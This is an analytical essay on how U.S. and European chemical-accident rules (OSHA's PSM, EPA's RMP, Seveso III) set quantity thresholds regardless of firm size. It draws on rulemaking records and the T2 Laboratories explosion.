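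OSHA proposed to cover all explosives manufacture, with no minimum quantity. The American Pyrotechnics Association objected that the requirements could place substantial burdens on fireworks makers without doing much for safety, and that other agencies already limited how much explosive material a worker could handle at once. In response, the United Steelworkers cited an explosives plant where 60 workers had died in 50 years. The union said that five of the plant's six earlier major accidents involved process hazards that no existing OSHA standard addressed. OSHA incorporated the new requirements by reference into its separate explosives standard.

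### One threshold for the whole programme

A covered employer must comply with fourteen elements. The employer first compiles written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, including the maximum intended inventory, safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the consequences of exceeding them. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis to work out how the process could fail and what would follow. The team must include someone experienced in that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. It can use a simple checklist or a more demanding method such as a hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow, temperature or pressure departed from the design. The employer must act on the findings promptly, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

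Other elements deal with daily work. The employer must write operating procedures, certify every year that they are current, and give operators refresher training at least every three years. It must inspect and test tanks, pipes, relief valves and pumps. It must check a contractor's safety record before hiring, and issue a permit before anyone welds near a covered process. Before changing the process, it must review the change's technical basis and safety effects, unless it is only replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. This requirement, called management of change, is meant to prevent the kind of failure that destroyed the Flixborough plant. The remaining elements are employee participation, safety reviews before start-up, incident investigation, emergency planning, compliance audits and rules on trade secrets.

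A process just over the threshold must meet all the same requirements as a refinery. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, suggested that each firm do the hazard analysis and use the results to decide which other requirements it needed. OSHA replied that Congress had ruled this out by listing fourteen minimum elements for the standard in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. OSHA also cited Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group whose members reported that most, if not all, process incidents involved a breakdown in at least one element.

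The amount of work still varies with the process. The rule's text in eCFR requires a hazard analysis "appropriate to the complexity of the process", so one chlorine tank and its pipework may need a few days of study, while a refinery unit needs months. OSHA also let small employers with batch processes analyse one representative batch, provided the chemistry changes little between batches. Employers don't have to send any of this work to OSHA for approval. OSHA also decided not to make them report that they had a covered process, reasoning that EPA already collected similar information. By contrast, a Seveso operator must notify the authority, and an upper-tier operator must submit a safety report.

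### EPA's three programme levels

The Environmental Protection Agency's companion rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP), protects people outside the facility. The law firm DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) describes it as one of EPA's primary tools for evaluating how companies prevent and respond to chemical accidents. It applies to the owners and operators of "stationary sources", in practice fixed sites. The rule covers any process that holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance, and EPA assigns each covered process to one of three levels.

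| Level | Which processes | What the operator owes |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | The worst-case release would not reach the public, and no release in the past five years caused specified serious harm off site | Very limited prevention duties |
| Program 2 | Processes that fit neither of the other levels | A simplified prevention programme |
| Program 3 | Processes outside Program 1 that PSM also covers, or that belong to one of ten listed industries | A prevention programme close to PSM |

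Distance and accident history therefore matter under EPA's rule but not under PSM. A tank in open country may qualify for Program 1 while an identical tank beside a housing estate does not. To find out, the operator has to model how far a cloud or blast would travel, which makes the trigger harder to apply but a better measure of the risk. A process that PSM covers goes into Program 3 if it cannot qualify for Program 1, even if its owner has ten employees. A fertiliser retailer that stores ammonia can be in Program 2, because PSM excludes retail facilities and EPA's rule does not.

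### Why OSHA did not exempt small firms

In its proposal, OSHA asked whether all the covered industries needed to meet all the provisions, and said it was concerned about the effect on small businesses. The rulemaking drew more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of hearing testimony. Most participants who addressed the question opposed exempting small facilities that held threshold quantities, saying that the potential for a catastrophe depends on "the amount of chemical present rather than on the size of facility". OSHA agreed, but it also accepted a suggestion from several of them that small employers should get special help.

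Some of these participants had commercial reasons to oppose an exemption. The exhibits OSHA cites for this view include those of BP America and Amoco, two large oil companies. A large company that already pays for a safety programme gains nothing when smaller competitors avoid the expense. Wide agreement among those who answered is therefore weak evidence for the argument, though the argument may still be right. It has to be judged on its premises, some of which OSHA's published answer does not state.

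One premise behind the refusal to exempt small firms is that the quantity of a chemical in a process determines how bad an accident can be. This is largely right physically, since a tank cannot release more than it contains. But PSM protects employees, and the number within reach of a release depends on the size of the plant. A release that would endanger 300 workers at a large factory might endanger six at a small one. OSHA itself excludes remote, unstaffed facilities, which implies that exposure matters as well as quantity. The better defence of covering small firms is that each of the six workers faces as much danger as each of the 300 and has the same claim to protection. That argument rests on fairness to workers, and it would hold even if no small plant could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Bhopal.

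The argument also holds only if small firms are about as likely as large ones to have an accident. If small firms rarely had releases, exempting them would lead to few deaths, however much chlorine they held. The participants spoke only of potential, so they didn't address likelihood. Elsewhere in the preamble, OSHA observed that small employers tend to be more flexible, and that workers trained for several jobs may better understand how one fault leads to another. In 1994, however, EPA remarked that smaller operations were less aware of their risks. Neither remark gives an accident rate. If EPA was right, an exemption would have removed the duty to study hazards from the firms that would learn most from doing so.

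OSHA also assumed that a programme modelled on the practice of large chemical companies would work in a small plant. Its most specific evidence is a letter from the manager of one small plant that had adopted process safety management. He wrote that staff had begun to question technology more than 35 years old, that yields had improved, and that he expected savings of 4 to 7 percent of an operating budget. Organization Resources Counselors, a consulting group that had recommended this type of standard, attached the letter to its submission to OSHA. The letter shows that a small plant can do the work and benefit from it, but not that a typical small plant would, since the group had good reason to choose a success.

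OSHA's concern was about small businesses, but the participants answered about small facilities. These are different categories, since a family firm may own one large plant and a multinational may own a depot with five staff. The case against exempting small facilities is strong because a small building can contain a great deal of chlorine. The same reasoning applies to small businesses, because the chlorine is equally hazardous whoever owns it. But it doesn't address OMB's objection, which was based on small businesses having less money and fewer engineers to meet the same requirements.

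### The budget office's objection

In comments filed in September 1990, OMB argued that the standard might impose high costs on small employers for few benefits, and so could be anticompetitive. A hazard analysis costs money even for a simple process, and a large manufacturer can spread that expense over far more sales. If small firms close or sell their businesses as a result, the rule helps their larger competitors.

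OSHA answered with estimates from its final impact analysis.

| | All industry | Small businesses | Small-business share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost per year, years 1–5 | $863.5 million | $88.9 million | 10.3% |
| Gross cost per year, years 6–10 | $390.1 million | $33.0 million | 8.5% |

Small firms would thus bear about a tenth of the cost. OSHA forecast that 21 percent of the deaths avoided and 9 percent of the lost-workday injuries avoided would be in small establishments. On these numbers, the claim of few benefits is wrong, at least for deaths, because small firms' share of the deaths avoided is about twice their share of the cost. The comparison is slightly imprecise because OSHA gives costs for small businesses but benefits for small establishments, some of which belong to large companies.

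The objection about competition is stronger. OSHA estimated that, if companies could pass none of the cost on to customers, profits would fall by an average of 3.2 percent at small establishments, almost three times the 1.1 percent at large ones. OSHA called the overall effect reasonable, and an average loss of 3.2 percent would not ruin most businesses. But the estimates ranged from 0.09 percent in the least affected industry group to 15.7 percent in the most affected. A small firm in a badly affected group could have lost much more than the average, and OSHA's reply did not estimate how many firms might leave the market.

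OSHA answered in part that small firms could avoid the rule. It lowered its estimate of their costs in the final analysis after allowing for inventory reduction and for firms learning to comply more cheaply. A business could stay below the threshold by ordering smaller shipments more often, or it could spread its stock around the site so that a leak in one storage area would not set off a release from another. Either step improves safety by reducing the largest possible release at one place, although smaller shipments require more deliveries. A firm could not easily escape a revenue trigger by reducing its revenue, and doing so would not make its chlorine tank any safer.

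### A forecast without a deadline

During the rulemaking, companies complained that OSHA's preliminary cost estimate of $638 million a year was too low, and OSHA raised it to $863.5 million a year for the first five years. It then subtracted the expected gains from higher productivity, less property damage and fewer deaths and injuries, which left a net cost of about $143.5 million a year. That net figure depends on how accurately OSHA forecast the number of accidents the rule would prevent. In years six to ten, OSHA expected savings to exceed direct costs in most industry groups.

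OSHA predicted that, after five years, injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents would fall by at least 80 percent. OMB doubted this. OSHA pointed to data from the industrial gas company Air Products and Chemicals, which suggested that a comprehensive programme with a hazard analysis could reduce accident and injury rates by 97.5 percent. It also cited a safety consultant who had dealt with 500 companies of all sizes over 15 years. Among those committed to a similar long-term programme, the median improvement was nearly 75 percent after the third year. However, the consultant's figure measures improvement in safety programmes rather than reductions in injuries, and companies that volunteer for such a programme may be better managed to begin with.

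OMB cited a power plant project on the St. Johns River where accidents fell by 56 percent. OSHA replied that the plant's hazards were lower and its programme less comprehensive, so it was "not unreasonable to assume" that a full programme with the force of law would cut accidents by about another 25 percentage points. The direction of the effect is plausible, since all the examples point to fewer accidents or better safety programmes. The 80 percent figure looks more like a convention, and OSHA defended it as consistent with the rates it had used for its rules on electrical work and on locking out machinery.

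OMB also proposed a sunset clause, under which the rule would expire after five years unless it had significantly reduced accidents. OSHA refused, arguing that the rule might expire before it was fully in force, since employers had until May 1997 to complete their first hazard analyses. It added that the chemicals would stay dangerous for as long as industry used them. Both points are fair, but without the clause there was no deadline for checking whether the rule had reduced accidents as forecast. OSHA said only that it might amend the rule if experience or a retrospective study gave it reason to.

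Accident totals are a poor substitute for such a study. The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* reports that companies filed 131 reports of accidental chemical releases in 2025, up from 83 in 2021, with the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the federal body that investigates such accidents. Accidents that killed or injured someone rose from 60 to 89 over the same period. The reporting system is recent, so companies may simply have become better at filing. The totals also don't separate processes that PSM covers from those it doesn't. A test of the 1992 forecast would compare serious accidents in covered processes before and after the rule, ideally alongside similar processes just under the thresholds.

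### Where the employer's size does count

The PSM trigger does not depend on firm size, but size affects the help an employer gets and the fines it pays. In 1992 OSHA attached two non-mandatory appendices to the rule, one with guidance on how to comply and the other with sources of further information, and presented them as an immediate step for small businesses. It was also preparing an outreach programme for them. This kind of help addresses small firms' actual disadvantage, a shortage of expertise, without reducing workers' protection. It is useful only if the agency keeps funding it, and OSHA made no funding commitment in the preamble.

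Fines depend more directly on firm size. Section 17(j) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the authorities to consider the size of the employer's business when they set a penalty, along with the gravity of the violation and the employer's good faith and record. In July 2025 OSHA extended the 70 percent reduction available to employers with ten or fewer workers to those with up to 25. Smaller reductions are available to employers with up to 250. OSHA counts workers across all of an employer's workplaces, so a multinational gets no size reduction for a depot with five staff.

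Suppose a firm with 20 employees keeps 2,000 pounds of chlorine in one tank and has never done a hazard analysis. It has broken the same rule and must correct the violation in the same way as a large chemical company, but its size could reduce a $10,000 penalty to $3,000. Although the discount makes the law more affordable without exempting the tank, it also weakens the deterrent. A firm that expects few inspections and a small fine may put off the analysis, leaving its workers with less protection than the rule requires.

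### The two rules in late 2026

As of 13 August 2026, the eCFR text of PSM still applies the two quantity tests OSHA adopted in 1992 and still contains no exemption for small employers.

EPA's rule has been much less stable. EPA amended it in 2017, reversed several of those amendments in a rule signed in November 2019, and expanded the duties again in a rule signed in February 2024. On 24 February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to revise the 2024 rule, including its provisions on analysing safer technologies and alternatives, which require some sites to consider whether they could use a less dangerous chemical or process. According to The New Lede, the proposal would also reverse a requirement for third-party audits after a serious accident and remove or change many of the provisions that make information about facilities public.

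EPA extended the comment period to 11 May 2026. *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reported on 7 August that observers expected a final rule later in the year. The 2024 amendments stand until EPA issues that rule. The timing matters to companies because several of the affected duties are due to begin in May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. EPA estimates that its proposed changes would save companies around $240 million a year.

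EPA says the proposal would avoid duplication and bring its programme back into line with PSM. Adam Finkel, who directed health standards at OSHA from 1995 to 2000, told The New Lede that OSHA's requirements are "always weaker" than EPA's and that harmonisation means choosing the weaker set. His criticism deserves to be taken seriously because OSHA wrote its standard for people inside the plant, and its fourteen elements do not include informing the neighbours. The dispute is about what a covered site must do, not whether a small company with a large tank should be covered.

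## Why quantity can stand in for hazard, and how the numbers were set

A rule that ignores the owner's size depends heavily on its quantities. If the threshold for chlorine is too low, a small firm must pay for studies that protect almost nobody, and if it is too high, people live beside a tank that nobody has analysed. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) explains how the agency chose the quantities for its Risk Management Program. Congress had required that explanation and told EPA to list at least 100 substances, naming 16 itself, including chlorine, ammonia and methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal. EPA listed 77 toxic substances, 63 flammable ones and a class of high explosives, and used different reasoning for each group.

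### Scoring the poisons

EPA started from 360 extremely hazardous substances it had already listed for emergency planning. It kept mainly those in commercial production that evaporate easily, because a spilled chemical that stays liquid is unlikely to reach people living nearby. Vapour pressure measures how readily a liquid evaporates, and EPA first proposed a minimum of 0.5 millimetres of mercury for liquids. After several commenters objected, it raised the minimum to 10 millimetres, which removed 18 chemicals. It reasoned that plant staff could probably deal with a spill of a less volatile liquid before much of it evaporated.

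To set the thresholds, EPA gave each toxic substance a score:

ranking factor = IDLH / *V*

IDLH is short for "immediately dangerous to life and health". It is the highest concentration in air from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without irreversible harm or symptoms that hinder the escape. *V* is an index of how readily the substance becomes airborne. A low score therefore means high concern. For a gas, EPA set *V* at 1, on the assumption that the whole amount could escape into the air. For a liquid, it used a formula reproduced in Environment Canada's *Rationale for the Development of a List of Regulated Substances* (2002), a consultant's report written when Canada was adopting EPA's method:

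*V* = 1.6 × *M*<sup>0.67</sup> / (*T* + 273)

*M* is the molecular weight and *T* the boiling point in degrees Celsius. The formula estimates the fraction of a spilled pool that evaporates each minute if the pool is one centimetre deep and at its boiling point. The table applies the formula to acrolein, a toxic liquid used to make other chemicals, and compares the result with chlorine.

| | Chlorine | Acrolein |
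|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Gas | Liquid |
| IDLH (grams per cubic metre) | 0.087 | 0.011 |
| *V* | 1 | 1.6 × 56.06<sup>0.67</sup> / 325.5 ≈ 0.073 |
| Ranking factor | 0.087 | 0.157 |
| EPA threshold | 2,500 pounds | 5,000 pounds |

The published factor for acrolein is slightly higher than these rounded inputs give. The concentration at which acrolein is dangerous to breathe is about an eighth of chlorine's. Chlorine still has the lower threshold because a burst tank could release all of it into the air, while a pool of acrolein would boil away at about 7 percent a minute. If EPA had treated acrolein as a gas, its factor would have been 0.011 and its threshold 1,000 pounds.

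EPA then sorted the factors into bands, which appear in the web version of Environment Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*.

| Ranking factor | Threshold (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5,000 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 |
| 10 or more | 20,000 |

Environment Canada describes the aim as "equivalence of harm": a threshold amount of one toxic substance should do about as much damage as a threshold amount of another. The bands achieve this only loosely. The factors run from 0.007 for hydrogen selenide to about 77 for ethylenediamine, a range of nearly 11,000 to one, but the thresholds have a range of only 40 to one. If thresholds were strictly proportional to the factors, and hydrogen selenide's stayed at 500 pounds, ethylenediamine's would be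 more than 5 million pounds. EPA based the upper and lower limits partly on how industry packs and stores chemicals. It chose 500 pounds as the minimum because a drum holds roughly that much, and 20,000 pounds as the maximum because companies typically handle that much.

The score is also rough. For a liquid, *V* is a rate per minute, while for a gas it is the whole amount, so the two kinds of score have different units. They can rank substances plausibly but cannot predict casualties. EPA took the method from the planning thresholds, and in its account of those thresholds it says the method provides relative measures of concern rather than absolute risk. The agency also adjusted some results by hand, for reasons such as chemical reactivity or the way companies handle a substance. Formaldehyde solution scores 0.037, which would give it a threshold of 1,000 pounds, but EPA assigned it 15,000.

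### One number for flammables and one for explosives

For flammable substances, EPA concluded that the greatest danger to the public was a vapour cloud explosion, in which escaped gas or vapour mixes with air and ignites, as at Flixborough. Environment Canada reports that past accidents suggested such explosions were unlikely when the cloud held less than 10,000 pounds. EPA also calculated that detonating 10,000 pounds of flammable vapour could kill people 100 metres away. It therefore set a threshold of 10,000 pounds for all 63 substances. It considered this protective because a release of that size would probably put less than the full amount into the cloud.

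OSHA had already chosen the same figure for flammables, after an argument about what to count. The American Petroleum Institute wanted to count only the part of a liquid that would vaporise in a release, pointing out that most of a crude oil spill does not vaporise immediately. OSHA counted the full weight, giving up some accuracy so that an employer could tell from its inventory whether it was covered. Under the institute's approach, employers and inspectors would have had to agree on temperatures, pressures and release scenarios before they knew whether the rule applied, and the same substance might have been covered at some times and not at others. BP America thought a vapour test most appropriate but accepted the simpler test because it was easier to enforce.

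According to the institute's own guidance, most vapour cloud explosions followed releases of more than 5 tons (10,000 pounds), but some followed releases as small as 1 ton, so 10,000 pounds is not a physical limit.

EPA derived the explosives threshold from a scaling law for blast:

*D* = *K* × *W*<sup>1/3</sup>

*D* is the distance at which the blast reaches a chosen pressure, *W* is the weight of explosive expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT, and *K* is a constant that depends on the pressure. EPA chose an overpressure, or pressure above that of the surrounding air, of 3.0 pounds per square inch (psi). A blast of that strength can seriously damage buildings, throw people to the ground and injure them with flying glass. EPA wanted the quantity that would produce 3.0 psi at about 100 metres. In Environment Canada's tables, a charge of 1,000 pounds produces that pressure at 61 metres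 and a charge of 5,000 pounds produces it at 104 metres, so EPA settled on 5,000 pounds.

The threshold depends heavily on the pressure chosen. At 1.0 psi, which is less likely to kill but can still break windows, the effects of 1,000 pounds reach 131 metres in the same table. By the scaling law, about 450 pounds would reach 100 metres, so a threshold based on 1.0 psi would have been less than a tenth of EPA's. Physics determines how far a blast of a given strength travels, but EPA had to decide how much harm, and at what distance, should bring a site under the programme.

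More than 100 commenters, mostly distributors and users of explosives, objected that several agencies already regulated them. EPA replied that other rules do not change the properties of an explosive, and that it could take existing precautions into account when deciding what to require of covered sites.

### Borrowed lists and a weather model

OSHA chose its toxic and reactive chemicals by comparing existing lists, including those of New Jersey, Delaware, the World Bank, EPA and the first Seveso Directive. Every chemical it chose was on at least one of those lists. When the Office of Management and Budget questioned the list, OSHA replied that it had set the thresholds by consulting these sources and "relying on its own expertise".

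That description omits the calculations OSHA gives elsewhere in the same document. For reactive chemicals, OSHA calculated the quantity that would produce 2.3 psi at 100 metres. For toxic ones, it used a dispersion model, which estimates how a cloud thins as the wind carries it away. OSHA assumed a moderate wind of 4.3 metres per second, an hour-long release entirely as vapour, and no equipment to contain the cloud. It then rounded the results, usually upwards. Delaware had used a similar approach.

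Environment Canada notes that OSHA did not specify the concentration it treated as dangerous, so an outsider cannot reproduce the thresholds. EPA had also considered a dispersion model, and found that moderate and extreme weather gave quantities that differed about a hundredfold. OSHA's figures may still be reasonable, but they depend heavily on its choice to assume an average day's weather.

Several companies and trade groups asked OSHA for a published technical basis for its thresholds, partly so that OSHA could add chemicals consistently later. Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, offered a formula that combined toxicity with volatility. The formula gave a threshold of 450 pounds for arsine, a very poisonous gas, compared with OSHA's 100, and 200 pounds for acrylyl chloride, compared with OSHA's 250. OSHA kept its own numbers, arguing that it was reasonable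 to defer to lists that had withstood public scrutiny. EPA could not rely on that argument and declined to adopt OSHA's figures, because its statute specified factors that the thresholds had to take into account and because anyone could petition it to add a chemical.

Thresholds set by expert judgement can differ widely from those calculated by formula. In Canada, experts had set thresholds for about twenty toxic chemicals by consensus, and Environment Canada's consultant recalculated them with EPA's method. The threshold for thionyl chloride rose from 220 pounds to 15,000, while the one for hydrobromic acid fell from 5,000 pounds to 2,500. The formula may be wrong about thionyl chloride, but a critic can see which input to dispute, whereas the consultant found the experts' figures difficult to trace and reproduce.

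### One chemical under three laws

Acrolein shows how much the threshold can vary between regimes. Seveso III does not name it, so an operator would use the quantities for its hazard class. Its toxicity when inhaled should put it in class H1, which covers the most severe acute poisons.

| Law | Threshold for acrolein | Where the operator counts it |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety rule | 150 pounds (68 kilograms) | One process |
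| EPA's Risk Management Program | 5,000 pounds (2.3 tonnes) | One process |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 5 tonnes (about 11,000 pounds) | Whole establishment |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 20 tonnes (about 44,000 pounds) | Whole establishment |

The two American figures differ partly because OSHA's rule protects workers and EPA's protects neighbours. A worker may be standing beside the leaking valve, while the cloud has thinned by the time it reaches a neighbour, so it takes a larger release to put the neighbour in the same danger. Several commenters made this point to EPA, whose proposal had set lower thresholds than OSHA's for 15 chemicals. EPA then raised the thresholds for 71 of its 77 toxic substances. After that, only methyl chloride had a lower threshold than under OSHA's rule, because EPA counted its flammability as well as its toxicity.

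But the difference between workers and neighbours explains the direction of the gap better than its size.

| Chemical | OSHA (pounds) | EPA (pounds) | EPA figure divided by OSHA figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrolein | 150 | 5,000 | 33 |
| Acrylyl chloride | 250 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Arsine | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1.7 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

If distance to the fence were the main reason, the ratio should vary less than it does. The agencies' methods probably account for much of the variation. For instance, OSHA assumed that all the acrolein would escape as vapour, while EPA took into account that it is a liquid. EPA said it raised the upper limit to better reflect the substances' relative hazards, and did not present the change as an allowance for distance.

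The right threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. EPA's thresholds for local emergency planning use the same kind of ranking factor as its prevention programme, but they start at one pound instead of 500. A site that crosses a planning threshold has to notify the state commission so that the community can prepare, while one that crosses a prevention threshold has to assess its hazards, run a prevention programme and submit a plan. EPA justified the difference by arguing that the more onerous duties should start at larger and presumably more dangerous quantities. A lawmaker who borrows a threshold from another rule should therefore check how onerous the original duties were.

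The European figures are harder to explain. Environment Canada says that national authorities negotiated the thresholds in the 1996 directive. EPA's threshold for acrolein is less than half of Europe's lower-tier quantity, but its threshold for methyl isocyanate is 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), thirty times Europe's 0.15 tonnes. Chemistry alone evidently does not determine the thresholds, since EPA's formula ranks methyl isocyanate as less of a concern than acrolein, while the European negotiators, who revised some of their quantities after Bhopal, treated it as far worse.

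A lower threshold also does not always mean a stricter law. Suppose a company keeps 20 tonnes of acrolein at one site, in ten stores of 2 tonnes each, too far apart for one accident to involve two of them. None of the stores reaches EPA's threshold, but together they put the site in Seveso III's upper tier. OSHA's rule covers every store.

### Below the threshold

EPA warned that its threshold quantities "may not always represent a level below which no hazard exists". The danger of a release depends on the weather, the height of the leak, the pressure in the tank and who is nearby. Commenters asked EPA to adjust the thresholds for factors such as population density, safety devices and the operator's experience. EPA refused because it could find no workable way to do this nationwide, and because a chemical keeps its intrinsic hazard even in unusual surroundings. It preferred to address local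 conditions through the duties it placed on covered sites.

The general duty clause, section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act, covers amounts below the threshold. It applies to owners and operators of fixed sites who produce, process, handle or store any quantity of a listed substance "or any other extremely hazardous substance". They must identify the hazards of an accidental release using appropriate assessment techniques, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release that occurs. A company with 4,000 pounds of acrolein is below EPA's threshold but still has these duties. The clause still covers the 18 chemicals that EPA dropped from its list.

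The clause has no list of substances to limit what it covers. A 1989 Senate committee report said the law should presume a substance was extremely hazardous if its release caused death or serious injury through poisoning, fire or explosion. This presumption helps a prosecutor after an accident more than it helps a manager beforehand. Commenters told EPA they were unsure what the clause required and which substances it covered, and asked for guidance.

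OSHA also has a general duty clause, and its experience suggests that such a clause cannot replace a detailed rule. Before 1992, OSHA had to use national consensus standards and industry standards to support citations under the clause. The United Steelworkers complained that the agency repeatedly had to rely on it at the explosives plant where 60 workers had died. Thresholds solve this problem for larger quantities by giving the employer specific tasks and the inspector something to check. For smaller quantities, the employer still has a duty to be safe, but the government receives no plan to examine.

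EPA's list rule also exempts ammonia that a farmer holds for use as an agricultural nutrient, whatever the amount, as Congress authorised. The same tank at a fertiliser dealer counts towards the threshold. The exemption depends on the holder's occupation and the chemical's use rather than on company size, so very large farms also benefit, and it has no basis in the ranking factor. The rule expressly leaves the general duty clause unaffected.

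### When quantity makes a good trigger

None of these derivations includes the owner's revenue or number of employees. They also leave out the chance that a particular tank will fail, so they support a claim about how bad a release could be, and not about how often releases happen. Even for that narrower purpose, quantity works as a trigger only under certain conditions. Five seem to matter most:

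1. The thing counted is what does the harm.
2. More of it means a worse accident.
3. Someone can measure it beforehand.
4. A given amount keeps its meaning over time.
5. Staying below the threshold lowers the hazard.

The acrolein in a tank is what would poison the neighbours, so its quantity is more directly related to the hazard than a firm's employee count or sales. A regulator may still have to define carefully what it counts, as EPA did for mixtures. If a toxic substance is part of a mixture, the operator counts only the weight of the toxic substance. If a mixture containing a listed flammable substance itself meets the flammability criteria, the operator counts the weight of the whole mixture, because all of it can burn. EPA also rejected annual use as a measure, as OSHA had.

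If other things are equal, more of a substance makes an accident worse, though not always in proportion. Under the scaling law, eight times as much explosive doubles the distance at which a given pressure occurs, and so quadruples the area affected. Quantity is good enough for a threshold, which only has to separate larger dangers from smaller ones. It is a less reliable guide when the sites have very different surroundings, because other things are then not equal.

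The main strength of chemical quantity as a trigger is that a gauge can measure it before anything leaks. OSHA preserved this advantage, with some loss of accuracy, when it refused to count only the part of a liquid that could vaporise. An actual release would be the best evidence of danger, but a regulator who waited for one could not prevent it.

Five thousand pounds of acrolein will be as poisonous in twenty years as it was in 1994, though estimates of its toxicity may change. EPA took its toxicity values from a 1990 handbook, and Congress told it to review the list at least every five years. A review may correct an estimate or add a newly important chemical, but it does not have to account for a substance becoming more dangerous per pound every year. If the danger of a fixed amount changed quickly, the regulator would have to keep moving the threshold or accept that it no longer marked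 the same level of danger.

The last condition concerns what companies do to avoid the rule. A firm that cuts its acrolein from 6,000 pounds to 4,000 leaves EPA's programme, and the most it could release falls by a third. Splitting a stock is less clearly an improvement. By the scaling law, 6,000 pounds of explosive produces a blast pressure of 3.0 psi at about 111 metres. Two separate stores of 3,000 pounds would each produce that pressure at about 88 metres, and neither would exceed EPA's 1994 threshold. But the two circles together cover about a quarter more ground than the large one. The worst explosion is smaller, but if each small store is as likely to explode as the large one was, the expected damage is greater.

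## Where quantity thresholds miss the danger or move it

An unlisted chemical has no threshold, so a company can keep any amount of it without triggering the detailed duties. The largest documented gap of this kind in the United States involves chemicals that become dangerous when they react.

### Reactions that no list covers

The Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) examined 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction went out of control. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. In nearly 50 of the incidents, members of the public were injured or had to evacuate or shelter indoors. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rules covered.

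OSHA had listed as reactive the chemicals rated 3 or 4 for instability, on a scale of 0 to 4, in a 1975 catalogue by the National Fire Protection Association. The catalogue covers only 325 substances, and the association designed the ratings for emergency crews responding to fires. The ratings reflect how unstable a substance is by itself or with water, but not how it reacts with other chemicals. Yet 36 percent of the incidents came from incompatible chemicals, and another 35 percent came from runaway reactions, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. Only a tenth of the incidents involved chemicals rated 3 or 4, while about 60 percent involved chemicals that had no rating or a rating of 0. EPA did not use reactivity as a criterion for listing chemicals.

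A longer list would only partly help because, as the Chemical Safety Board put it, "reactivity is not necessarily an intrinsic property of a chemical substance". It depends on temperature, pressure, concentration, impurities and what else is in the vessel. Seveso III's method of giving each substance its own quantity works best for intrinsic properties. The directive's rule on substances formed in a runaway process covers some reactions, if somebody foresees them.

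The figure of more than half includes incidents from as far back as 1980, twelve years before OSHA issued its rule, so it shows what the lists of 2002 would have left out but is weak evidence of how well the rules worked. It is also a share of reactive incidents, where the lists were weakest, and not of all chemical accidents. The board called its data limited and found reported causes for only a fifth of the incidents. Still, more than 60 percent of the incidents with some causal information involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards, and over 90 percent of all the incidents involved hazards already described in public literature. A duty to study the process might therefore have prevented many of them.

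### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees, made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007 its 2,450-gallon reactor burst during the 175th batch. The explosion killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32, of whom 28 were working at neighbouring businesses. The Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) traces the explosion to a loss of cooling while molten sodium was reacting with an organic liquid, a step that gives off heat. Above 390 °F (199 °C), the sodium also began a much more violent reaction with the solvent.

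T2 used nothing on OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals or on EPA's list for the Risk Management Program. OSHA's rule also covers 10,000 pounds or more of flammable liquid, but OSHA tested the mixture from this step and found that it did not meet the definition. The additive was on EPA's separate list for emergency planning, so T2 should have reported it to local responders every year. T2 filed the reports but omitted the additive, probably because its consultant overlooked it.

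A design consultant had told T2 that it needed a hazard and operability study, but investigators found no evidence that anyone did one. Three of the first ten batches overheated unexpectedly. At batch 42 T2 increased the batch size by a third, again without any recorded analysis. If OSHA's rule had covered T2, the company would have had to analyse the process at the start and review the larger batch size before adopting it. It is less certain that T2 would have done either well, because neither owner had worked with reactive processes before and the rule doesn't explicitly tell analysts to look for reactive hazards.

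Counting explosive strength would not have put the reactor over EPA's threshold either. Investigators estimated that the explosion was equivalent to about 1,400 pounds of TNT, 28 percent of EPA's 1994 threshold for explosives. The blast pressure on which EPA had based that threshold reached only 225 feet (69 metres) from the reactor. The explosion still hurt 28 people outside the company.

### Criteria instead of a list

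In 2002, the Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA to cover combinations of chemicals and the conditions of the process. It suggested objective criteria, including the heat a reaction releases, the toxic gas it produces, the industry and the record of past incidents. The Board made a similar request to EPA.

A criterion such as heat of reaction reflects the danger better than a list of chemical names, but someone has to measure it. T2's chemist tested the recipe in a one-litre glass vessel and reported that he never took it above 380 °F. The second reaction appeared above 390 °F. If the law had asked T2 to classify its process from its own tests, the company would probably have put the reactor in a low class. A tonnage threshold needs only a gauge reading. Lawmakers who replace it with a criterion based on testing have to specify what the tests must cover and who checks them.

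OSHA was slow to act on the Chemical Safety Board's requests. In ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA*, the board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, complained that OSHA had not said when it might decide whether to extend its rule. The board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* describes a smaller request, that OSHA record reactive incidents in a way that would show whether prevention was improving. OSHA declined in 2003, published a request for information on possible changes to its rule in December 2013, and then began collecting the data. The board closed the request as met in 2021.

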